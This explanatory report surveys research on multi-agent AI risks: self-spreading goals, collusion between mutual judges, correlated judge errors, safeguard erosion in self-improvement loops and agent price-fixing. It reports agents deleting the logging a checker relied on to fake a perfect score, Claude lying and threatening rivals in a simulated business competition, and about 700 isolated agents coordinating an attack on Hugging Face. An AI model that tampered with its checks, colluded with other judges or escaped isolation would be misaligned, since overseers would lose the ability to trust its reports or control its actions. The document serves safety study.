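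The most effective defence was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions. This made the agent almost completely immune, even after the researchers searched for messages that would get past the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded affected agents to remove the goal from their files.

Agents with work to do passed on fewer goals than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. The researchers' usual search also produced nothing that spread successfully on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. On Moltbook itself, they found several attempts at such spread but no evidence that any was very successful.

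Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but currently limited. Their agents had little prior context and could edit their own instructions, and both conditions may have made adoption easier. But the search mainly targeted Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more determined effort against other models might succeed more often. The researchers also tried the search against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it failed even with benign actions.

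### A simple spreading rule

A rule borrowed from the study of epidemics shows how these defences work together. It is an illustration, not a result from the experiments. Let $R$ be the average number of new agents to which each affected agent passes a goal:

$$R = \text{contacts} \times \text{chance of adoption} \times \text{chance of retention}.$$

Retention means keeping the goal long enough to pass it on. With five contacts, a 0.1 chance of adoption and a 0.8 chance of retention, $R$ is $5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. One hundred affected agents would lead to 40 more, then 16, then about six, and the goal would die out. If the chance of adoption is 0.3 instead, $R$ is 1.2. One hundred affected agents would lead to 120 more, then 144, and so on until few unaffected agents remained.

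A goal can also die out by chance when $R$ is above 1. If each of the five contacts is independent, a goal that starts with a single agent and has an $R$ of 1.2 still disappears about 62% of the time. A goal that fails to spread in several small tests could therefore still spread in a large network.

A warning lowers the chance of adoption, and preventing agents from editing their own instructions lowers the chance of retention. Using different models can also help, because a message that works on one agent may work on every agent built from the same model. If half of the contacts run on an immune model, an $R$ of 1.2 falls to 0.6.

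The rule assumes that each contact has a fixed chance of success. That assumption fails when agents become more willing to do something after seeing it work for others.

### Copying what pays

Agents may adopt a behaviour without anyone asking them to, because they see it rewarded. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) studied this in a game with eight agents built on Qwen3-8B.

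In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude. Colluding multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2 if enough agents colluded and by 0.8 if too few did. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. All agents saw the choices and results before the next round. The models' weights stayed fixed, so any change in behavior came from this shared history.

Some agents had received extra training against collusion through one of two standard methods, DPO or GRPO. With a threshold of four colluders, agents without this training initially colluded 76.8% of the time, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO.

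The protection weakened over the rounds when a threshold of two or four made collusion easy. In one group of GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures discouraged collusion, which often fell almost to zero.

One agent's behaviour changes the incentives of the others. At a threshold of four, an agent that colludes needs at least three of the other seven to join in, and it breaks even on average if this happens half the time. If the others choose independently, enough of them would join in about 87% of the time at the DPO rate, but only 48% at the GRPO rate. Training that makes each agent less likely to collude therefore also makes collusion less profitable on average for the rest. Conversely, a few agents that drift towards collusion can make it profitable for everyone.

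The experiment doesn't establish that the agents were copying one another. The shared history included each agent's own rewards as well as the others' choices, so each agent could have learned mainly from its own results. A comparison in which agents saw only their own rewards would help separate the two explanations. The game also rewarded collusion directly, and three rounds are too few to show what happens over a long deployment.

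A single agent can tip in a similar way. In another test, Han and colleagues gave a GRPO-trained agent, working alone, easy maths problems that it could solve more efficiently without a coding tool. After five of these problems, its use of the tool on hard problems had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them from 59.2% to 45.2%.

A bargaining experiment gives clearer evidence of social pressure. Eight agents negotiated over a number, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. Agents broke their assigned roles more often when the sides were very uneven, such as one against seven, and the minority was especially likely to give way.

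The effects of training lasted better here than in the collusion game. Agents trained with DPO kept a low violation rate through all six rounds. The researchers also counted an unchanged offer as a violation, so some violations may reflect ordinary compromise.

### Misalignment contagion

Testing whether bad behaviour itself is contagious requires comparing agents that meet a malicious partner with agents that don't. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, made this comparison in more than 3,500 games using four models.

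Three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each can gain by betraying a partner but all do better if they cooperate. In some games, all three had the same neutral instructions. In others, a neutral agent played with one benevolent and one malicious agent. Before and after each game, the neutral agent answered yes-or-no questions designed to measure 12 traits.

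The researchers also tried two remedies in the mixed games. One repeated the agent's original instructions before every response. The other did this and also added statements that matched traits the agent had shown before the game, such as treating people with kindness.

The table shows the average change in four antisocial traits, including manipulativeness and willingness to deceive people to achieve a goal. The figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the agent became more antisocial.

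| Model | All neutral | With a malicious player | Instructions repeated | Instructions and earlier traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11 | 35 | 42 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 23 | 34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −8 | −7 | 9 | −16 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even when all the players were neutral, so the competition itself had an effect. The additional change in the mixed games is therefore the better measure of contagion. Contagion depended heavily on the model. The additional change was about 25 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek, while the other two models changed by no more than 2 points.

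Repeating the original instructions made matters worse for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the instructions leaving out traits such as agreeableness, which the model has without being told. The wording may also have contributed, since the instructions described the agent as "a competitive game player" and each repetition stressed competition.

Adding the earlier traits gave better results than repeating the instructions alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. The method doesn't require access to a model's weights, so developers can use it with commercial models. But it only preserves traits the agent already has, so it wouldn't correct an agent that had become antisocial before the first measurement.

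Every game started with fresh agents, so the study measured only changes within a conversation. These changes would matter in joint self-improvement only if they persisted, for example because the conversation was stored in memory or used as training data. The questionnaires measured what agents said about themselves, which may not match how they would act on other tasks.

### Rules that agents inherit

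A goal can become more common because the agents that hold it leave more descendants. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulated this in an economy of 100 farms run by AI agents. Half the farms grew hops and half grew barley, and each needed a partner with the other crop to make beer. Each agent then decided how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion.

A written list of principles, called a constitution, guided each agent. In every round, 40 farms were replaced, and farms that had invested more were more likely to win the vacant places. Each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won its place. The agents also revised their constitutions based on recent results, so principles could change as well as spread.

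Generosity is a disadvantage in this economy. Suppose 100 farms each produce the same amount of beer, 99 give away half of theirs, one gives away nothing, and nobody changes their principles. Each selfish farm invests twice as much as a generous one. On average, the original selfish farm's descendants would make up a majority of the farms after about 15 rounds, without it persuading or attacking anyone.

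Chassang compared three starting constitutions over 100 rounds, with ten runs of each. The simplest instructed agents to return at least half their beer to people. The second also instructed them to refuse trade with partners that weren't committed to giving at least 40%. The third added a requirement that partners be selective about their own partners.

| Starting constitution | Beer given to people | Successful trades |
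|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 13.9% | 99.1% |
| Share, and trade only with those who share | 21.6% | 91.8% |
| Share, and also require partners to be selective | 26.7% | 76.3% |

Refusing to trade with selfish agents slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Over the last 20 rounds, the share given to people fell to about 6% under all three constitutions. The third constitution gave people a larger share of the beer than the second, but its strict enforcement led agents to reject so many trades that people didn't receive significantly more in total.

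The principles usually faded gradually. Commitments to people became weaker or conditional, or gave way to notes about which seeds grew best. Competition between farms probably explains part of this, but repeated rewriting may also contribute, and it could erode a single agent's principles too. The comparison varied only the starting constitution, so it can't separate these causes.

A more flexible constitution worked better. Agents following it gave beer to people and refused to trade with outsiders only when enough of the population followed the same rules. In the mathematical version, they give nothing when in the minority, which helps them survive until they can recover. People would have to accept that such agents stop helping them when support for the rule is weakest.

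In this model, whole agents reproduce, but Chassang suggests that the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is better described as ideas spreading from one agent to another. The enforcement rules also depend on each agent being able to read its partner's constitution. If an agent acquired an unwanted trait through subliminal learning, its constitution could stay the same, and its partners would keep trading with it.

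## Shared errors and incomplete tests when AI systems judge each other's changes

Asking ten AI systems instead of one to judge a change helps only to the extent that the ten make different mistakes. In joint self-improvement, the judges' verdicts decide which changes are kept, so a flaw that they all miss carries over into the next round. Even accurate judges can approve a flawed change, because they can assess it only on the cases in the acceptance test.

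### What ten opinions are worth

Suppose $n$ judges score the same change. Each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of ten independent judges would cut the error variance to 0.1 of a single judge's. If the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.5, ten judges cut it only to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Since 1/0.55 is about 1.8, they reduce the variance about as much as two independent judges would. A thousand judges would still leave a variance of just over 0.5, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. Averaging also doesn't remove a constant bias. If every judge scores long answers two points too high, the panel's average for those answers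 will also be two points too high.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones.

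The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer needs a set of questions with trusted answers to find the best judge.

Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were wrong about 29 of them, which would almost never happen with independent judges. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on these questions.

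A vote can also discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### Better judges share more of their errors

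More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Part of that difference may come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. However, agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

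*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers in 400 comparisons.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
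| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six of these larger models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six larger and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A panel needs accurate judges as well as independent ones. The five small models are equivalent to twice as many independent judges as GPT, Claude and Grok, but they are wrong far more often. Still, adding them to the six larger models improved the majority vote, because the two groups make different mistakes. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, this mixed panel did best of all, at 71.3%. On the same comparisons, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68.0% of the time, below the three models' individual average of 71%.

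Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than developers hope. In the first set of comparisons, larger models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a larger model and a small one was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues don't know why the larger models' errors are so correlated. Training three small models with a common reinforcement learning method did not reproduce the effect.

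Similarity also makes models less useful as teachers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones. The strong models improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the weaker models. Developers of a self-improving population of models therefore have a reason to keep it varied, even if they care only about performance.

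### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that has a fact wrong will probably accept the same mistake when it judges another model's answer. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although those models scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

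*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models strongly preferred their own answers to medical questions. Eight models answered 620 questions from US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. The study compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Both ranks concern the same text, so a model is not counted as biased just because it writes well.

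Every model favoured its own answers, even the models whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. Showing the models' names slightly reduced this preference, by about 0.09 positions, so hiding them does not solve the problem. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was roughly half as large.

The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models with judges that never scored their own text. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Familiar wording seems to be part of the cause. Text from the same family was easier for a judge to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Changing which families were on the judging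 panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

Some judges don't show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost none in older, weaker Claude models and found that Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too harshly. A related problem depends on how the developer sets up the check. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models miss risky actions more often when the actions appear as their own previous steps than when a user presents them in a new conversation.

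A judge's small preference for its own family can have a large effect over many rounds. In a hypothetical population, half the agents come from family A and half from family B, and all are equally good. Each place in the next round goes to the winner of a comparison between two randomly chosen agents. When the two agents come from different families, a judge from family A picks A's agent 55% of the time, which is close to the average support that Awuni and colleagues measured within a family. Family A's share rises to 52.5% after one round and to about 89% after 20. If judges from both families took equal turns and had equally strong preferences, the effect would cancel out on average.

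### Agents that make the same choice

The same uniformity affects what agents propose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 of them named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents were free to choose something impressive to build. Over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

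An improvement round with 30 such agents might produce far fewer than 30 distinct ideas. Their mistakes can also add up. In a third experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent was trying to get its own work done, and a lone agent using the same tactic would have had no other agents to crowd out.

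Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Agents in a self-improving population may be more like the ones in the experiment, especially if they share a starting model and learn from the same pool of experience.

### Whom an agent believes

Agents that judge each other's work also have to decide when to trust each other. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports.

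Newer models handled this better. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The scouts followed scripts, so the test doesn't cover a scout that adapts its lies to avoid detection.

A "hidden profile" test requires the opposite skill: giving enough weight to one agent's information when the rest of the group leans the other way. Suppose four agents choose between two job applicants. All four know the same two strengths of the first applicant, and each knows a different strength of the second. Together they know four strengths of the second applicant and two of the first, but if they discuss only what they all know, they will wrongly choose the first.

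Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other Claude models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, because the shared evidence favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the extra errors in these groups came from dividing the information among agents that then failed to combine it.

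Making agents more sceptical might help them against the lying scout but hurt them in the hidden-profile test. Anthropic suggests borrowing from human institutions, which protect a lone witness but discount testimony from people with something to gain.

### False beliefs that outlast their source

An error can persist in agents' memory after the agent that introduced it has gone. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of six agents. One promoted a false claim about something that didn't exist, and the other five had no instruction to favour it. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, read their neighbours' messages and updated their private notes. Any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which others could find in the next round.

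When simply asked about the claims, the ten models accepted at most 9.1% of them. After ten rounds in a group of five agents, an average of 33.7% to 96.0% of the agents accepted the claim, depending on the model and who could message whom. Larger models weren't reliably safer, as average acceptance rose from 85.0% with Qwen3-8B to 94.5% with Qwen3-32B.

Removing the promoter after five rounds changed acceptance of the claim by less than one percentage point, because its articles and the other agents' notes remained. A reminder to think independently lowered acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. Publishing articles that refuted the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent lowered it to 27.8%.

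The contrast between 9.1% and 96.0% exaggerates what the group contributes, because agents in the group can read the promoter's articles while a model given only the question cannot. Acceptance stayed high even when the other agents never published anything, so the promoter's material may account for much of the effect. A lone agent reading the same articles would be a better comparison. The result on removal applies more directly to joint self-improvement. If agents have copied a false lesson into their own memories, deleting the agent that first wrote it won't correct the copies.

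### Changes that only look better

Tests with known correct answers avoid many of these problems, but they have errors of their own, partly because they are often small. The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own harnesses, first tries each new agent on ten tasks. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), agents that do well enough go on to a test of about 60 tasks, and only the strongest reach 200. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on ten of them has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

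Selecting the change with the highest score makes test noise more misleading. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how far the winner's measured gain overstates its real one. If ten candidates are equally good and the test has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 7.7 points above the true value on average. With 100 candidates, the gap grows to about 12.5 points. A larger population of AI systems that proposes more changes therefore needs a more precise test so that developers don't overestimate the gains.

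Harmful changes can also pass the test. Suppose a change lowers the success rate by 5 points and the test has a standard error of 5 points. A rule that accepts any measured improvement will accept this change 16% of the time. When it does, the change will appear to raise the success rate by about 2.6 points on average.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) offers a stricter acceptance test. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and adds up the evidence as results come in. A simple test of this kind starts with a score of 1, which goes up by half whenever only the new version solves a task and falls by half whenever only the old one does. The developer accepts the change if the score reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks at the results. Eight wins with no losses would be enough, since $1.5^8$ is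 about 25.6.

An ordinary significance test requires choosing the number of tasks in advance, which can miss small gains if the number is too low or waste computing if it is too high. *SAGE* (2026) also compares old and new versions task by task, and keeps an edit only when noise alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each decision, so errors can still accumulate over a long run. A system that judges 30 worthless changes could have up to a 79% chance of accepting at least one. Ten such systems could accept up to 15 worthless changes between them on average, and sharing code could spread each mistake to the other systems. *PACE* rejects a correction for the number of decisions because one version was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

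### Breaking the measurement

A real rise in the score doesn't help if an agent achieved it by disabling the check. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often agents write fake tool output without running the tool. The harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran, and the checking program counted a faked result if the model reproduced those markers in its own text.

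One agent got a perfect score after only two changes to its code by removing the part that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking program then had nothing to find, and the agent could go on faking results. Another agent made real progress on the fault but scored only 1.67, so a rule that keeps the highest-scoring agent would choose the wrong one.

Such cheating was more common when the researchers didn't hide the checking functions from the agents. Hiding them is harder in a population whose members write tests for one another. In Group-Evolving Agents, a patch that disabled a check could also spread to a partner's child, and the child's perfect score would then make it more likely to be chosen as a parent.

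### How overlapping safeguards hide a loss

An agent can also lose a safeguard without cheating or visibly causing more harm. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied agents with several written rules against the same danger. As long as one rule still prevents the harm, deleting another changes almost nothing that a test can measure. The acceptance test then compares only how well the agent does its work with and without the deleted rule.

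In one environment, an agent handled tasks in simulated apps and kept notes with login details, some of which belonged to other users. Four rules protected those users, including one that required the agent to label each note with its owner and another that required it to compare the login details with those of the person making the request. When the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of these two rules was enough by itself.

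Deletions that left the agent protected caused new harm in 1.6% of the tasks designed to tempt it, compared with 42.2% for deletions that left it unprotected. An acceptance test with four such tasks would detect the first kind of deletion, which looks harmless, about 6% of the time.

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. In most loops, a program proposed deleting one safeguard per round, so the experiments measure how the tests respond to such proposals rather than how often they arise in practice. The table shows results from the login environment, with six loops for each rule. The last column shows how often the final agents misused another person's login details after the researchers replaced DeepSeek with the weaker Qwen3-30B.

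| What the acceptance test required | Loops that ended unprotected with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, and no harm beyond a low limit in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and still safe with any one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| Statistical evidence of improvement | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

The 120 extra runs prevented immediate danger, but five of those six agents were still one deletion away from it. Switching models exposed this because Qwen relied on different rules from DeepSeek. Two stronger models caused much less trouble when run with the eroded harnesses, so this erosion matters most when a developer moves a harness to a weaker model.

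The statistical test did well here because deleting a rule rarely improved the agent's work, so most apparent improvements were noise. But the test was so strict that it accepted a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points in only 8% of decisions.

The statistical test worked less well when safeguards slowed the agent down. In a second environment, an agent that deleted old files had only three steps for each task. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove the most important rule, which was to ask the owner first. Performance did improve, but the test gave too little weight to the loss of safety.

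A larger test could make this worse. When the most important rule lowered the agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points, all six loops with 20 tasks per test kept their protection, but all six with 40 tasks lost it. The larger test better detected the gain from dropping the rule, while most of its tasks were unrelated to harm.

A harness can also become less safe without losing any safety rules. When So and colleagues ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, three times, it kept every safety rule word for word, but it added an instruction to log in with the stored details to two of the three resulting harnesses. DeepSeek still followed the safety rules with these two harnesses. Qwen misused another person's details in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original harness.

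### Why fifty clean cases prove little

A made-up example shows the size of the problem. Three independent safeguards each catch 90% of violations, so all three miss a violation with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%. Without one of them, the miss rate is 1%, ten times as high. An acceptance test with 50 attempted violations then shows no failure with probability

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61.$$

The test finds no failures about 60% of the time after the loss, compared with 95% before it. It would need about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

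A lost safeguard is easier to detect if another is switched off during the test. If all three were present beforehand, the remaining two miss 1% of violations, an average of half a case in 50. If one was already gone, the last safeguard misses 10%, an average of five cases in 50, and the test shows at least one failure more than 99% of the time. The rule from So and colleagues uses this idea by requiring an agent to stay safe with any one safeguard removed. In the file-deletion environment, the rule kept all the loops protected, but the share of tasks the agents solved was 35 percentage points lower.

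Developers can also stop agents from editing safety rules. When So and colleagues protected only the rule about asking the owner, all six loops stayed safe, with a loss of 5 points. But developers have to know which rules matter, and an agent may work around a protected rule by changing other text. In one run with the login rules protected, the agent added advice against extra account checks.

### When the safeguards belong to different systems

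*Masked Erosion* studied one agent at a time, so applying its result to several systems is an inference. The same example suggests that the danger could be greater with several systems.

Suppose the three safeguards belong to three systems. System A refuses suspicious requests, B reviews A's code and C controls access to files. In the same round, each system proposes to drop its own check because it takes time. The developer tests each proposal on 50 violations with the current versions of the other two systems. Each proposal has about a 60% chance of showing no failure. If the tests are independent, the probability that all three proposals pass and the next round starts with no safeguards is $0.605^3$, or about 22%.

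A single system that dropped the same checks one after another would be much less likely to lose them all. It could easily lose the first check, but dropping a second would raise the miss rate to 10%, which the test would catch more than 99% of the time. The additional risk comes from accepting changes that nobody has tested together. Testing the three new versions as a group before keeping any of them would reveal the problem immediately.

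Sharing a harness could cause a similar failure. If system A runs on a strong model and drops a rule it doesn't need from its harness, a weaker system B that copies the harness may lose the only rule it reliably follows. A's own tests would not reveal the harm, because it would appear only in B.

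## Collusion between systems that improve each other

Two AI systems that judge each other's changes can both benefit from approving everything. A developer would then see two approvals, but neither would be a real check. Nobody has documented AI judges colluding this way. But experiments show that AI agents can fix prices, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for.

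### Four things that look alike

If agents A and B review each other's code and B approves a faulty change from A, the developer can't tell from the approval alone whether the agents colluded.

The agents may have cooperated as the developer intended. A explained its change through the company's messaging tool, and B made an honest mistake. Communication that the developer allows and can read isn't collusion, even if the result is bad.

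B may also run on the same model as A and have the same blind spot, in which case neither agent reacted to the other. Identical systems often make the same choice without coordinating, like the 18 agents in Anthropic's experiment that gave their branches the same name.

In tacit coordination, the agents react to each other without discussing it. For example, agent A approves more of agent B's changes after B has approved A's, and both learn that being lenient gets their own changes approved. In an explicit agreement, they state the exchange, for instance when A promises to approve B's next change if B approves A's now.

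When system B approves a faulty change from system A, offering B the same change from an unfamiliar system helps distinguish a shared blind spot from collusion. If B still approves it, a blind spot is the likely cause. If B approves it only from A, and stops once A has rejected one of B's changes, then B is responding to how A treats it. Replacing B with a different model may remove a shared blind spot, but it may not prevent collusion, because two different models can still learn to reward each other's leniency.

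Agreements between agents can also be hard to classify. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three Claude agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. They often sabotaged one another before reaching a truce. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The contest ended a destructive conflict, but it served one user at the expense of the other two, on terms the agents had chosen themselves.

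### Why leniency can pay

A simple game shows when two judges would have a reason to be lenient with each other, approving changes regardless of quality. In each round, agents A and B judge each other's proposed changes. An agent gains when its own change is kept, and also when its partner's is rejected, because the two compete for places in the next round. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

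| | B is lenient | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **A is lenient** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A is strict** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer wants both judges to be strict, which gives the two agents the lowest total reward. If the agents meet only once, the developer gets this outcome, because A earns more by being strict whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B is lenient, 1 instead of 0 if B is strict), and the same is true for B.

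Repetition changes this. Suppose each agent stays lenient as long as its partner does, and becomes strict for good after a single rejection. Let $\delta$ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. Staying lenient is then worth $3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots$, while turning strict is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round. Leniency holds if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

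which simplifies to $\delta \ge 0.5$. At exactly 0.5, both choices are worth 6. At 0.8, leniency is worth 15 and turning strict only 9, while at 0.3 turning strict is better, at about 5.4 against 4.3.

The weight can also stand for the chance that the two agents will meet again. Two agents that always judge each other have a high weight, but a developer could lower it by drawing partners at random from a large population. Random pairing prevents less collusion if the shared memory that helps the population improve also lets every agent see all past verdicts, because a new partner could then punish a judge for having been strict with someone else.

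In the game, leniency can last once it has started, but agents won't necessarily reach it, since mutual strictness is also stable. Many training methods also reward an agent only for its current task, which gives it little reason to consider later rounds. But selection can produce mutual leniency without foresight. If pairs of lenient judges get more of their changes accepted, the next round will contain more agents like them.

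### When strictness earns nothing

The agents are tempted to be strict only because of the payoff of 5. If rejecting a partner's change brings no advantage, that payoff falls to 3, and leniency holds at any weight, including zero. The agents then need no agreement, memory or threat of punishment to stay lenient.

The Judge in Multi-Agent Evolve is in a similar position. It gets its full reward for any readable score, whether or not the score is correct. This gives it no incentive to be strict, so any pressure from the roles that write and answer the questions could make it more lenient.

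A developer could pay for strictness instead. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every proposed change is faulty and that a judge earns a bonus of $b$ for each one it rejects. Leniency then holds only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{2+b}{4}.$$

A bonus of 1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. A bonus of 2 raises it to 1, so no agent that discounts the future at all would stay lenient. In practice most proposals aren't faulty, so a bonus for every rejection would also teach judges to reject good changes. The developer has to know which changes deserve rejection, and one way is to plant some known faults among them.

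Two competing judges initially have an advantage over a single system that judges its own work, because each benefits from finding the other's mistakes. Repeated interaction between them can remove that advantage.

### Agents that fix prices

Anthropic tested a similar incentive in a market. Three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this game, which economists call Bertrand competition, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers have a reason to keep undercutting one another until the price is close to cost.

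When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

In theory, larger groups should find this harder. If $n$ sellers share the full profit equally, each gets $1/n$ of it in every round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once and nothing afterwards, so the agreement holds only if

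$$\frac{1/n}{1-\delta}\ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

Three sellers need a weight of at least 0.67, and eight need 0.875. By the same reasoning, a bargain among many AI judges would probably be more fragile than one between two.

The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The price matching is harder to interpret, because fierce competition also leads sellers to the same price, and identical models may independently pick the same number. Anthropic doesn't report how far the prices stayed above cost. A better test would be to raise one seller's price and see whether the others follow. The agents were instructed to maximise profit, which gave them a direct reason to collude. Their weights didn't change between rounds.

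Being alike doesn't always help agents cooperate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other but still all ended up betraying one another at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

Training can make AI systems more likely to form cartels. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

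### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

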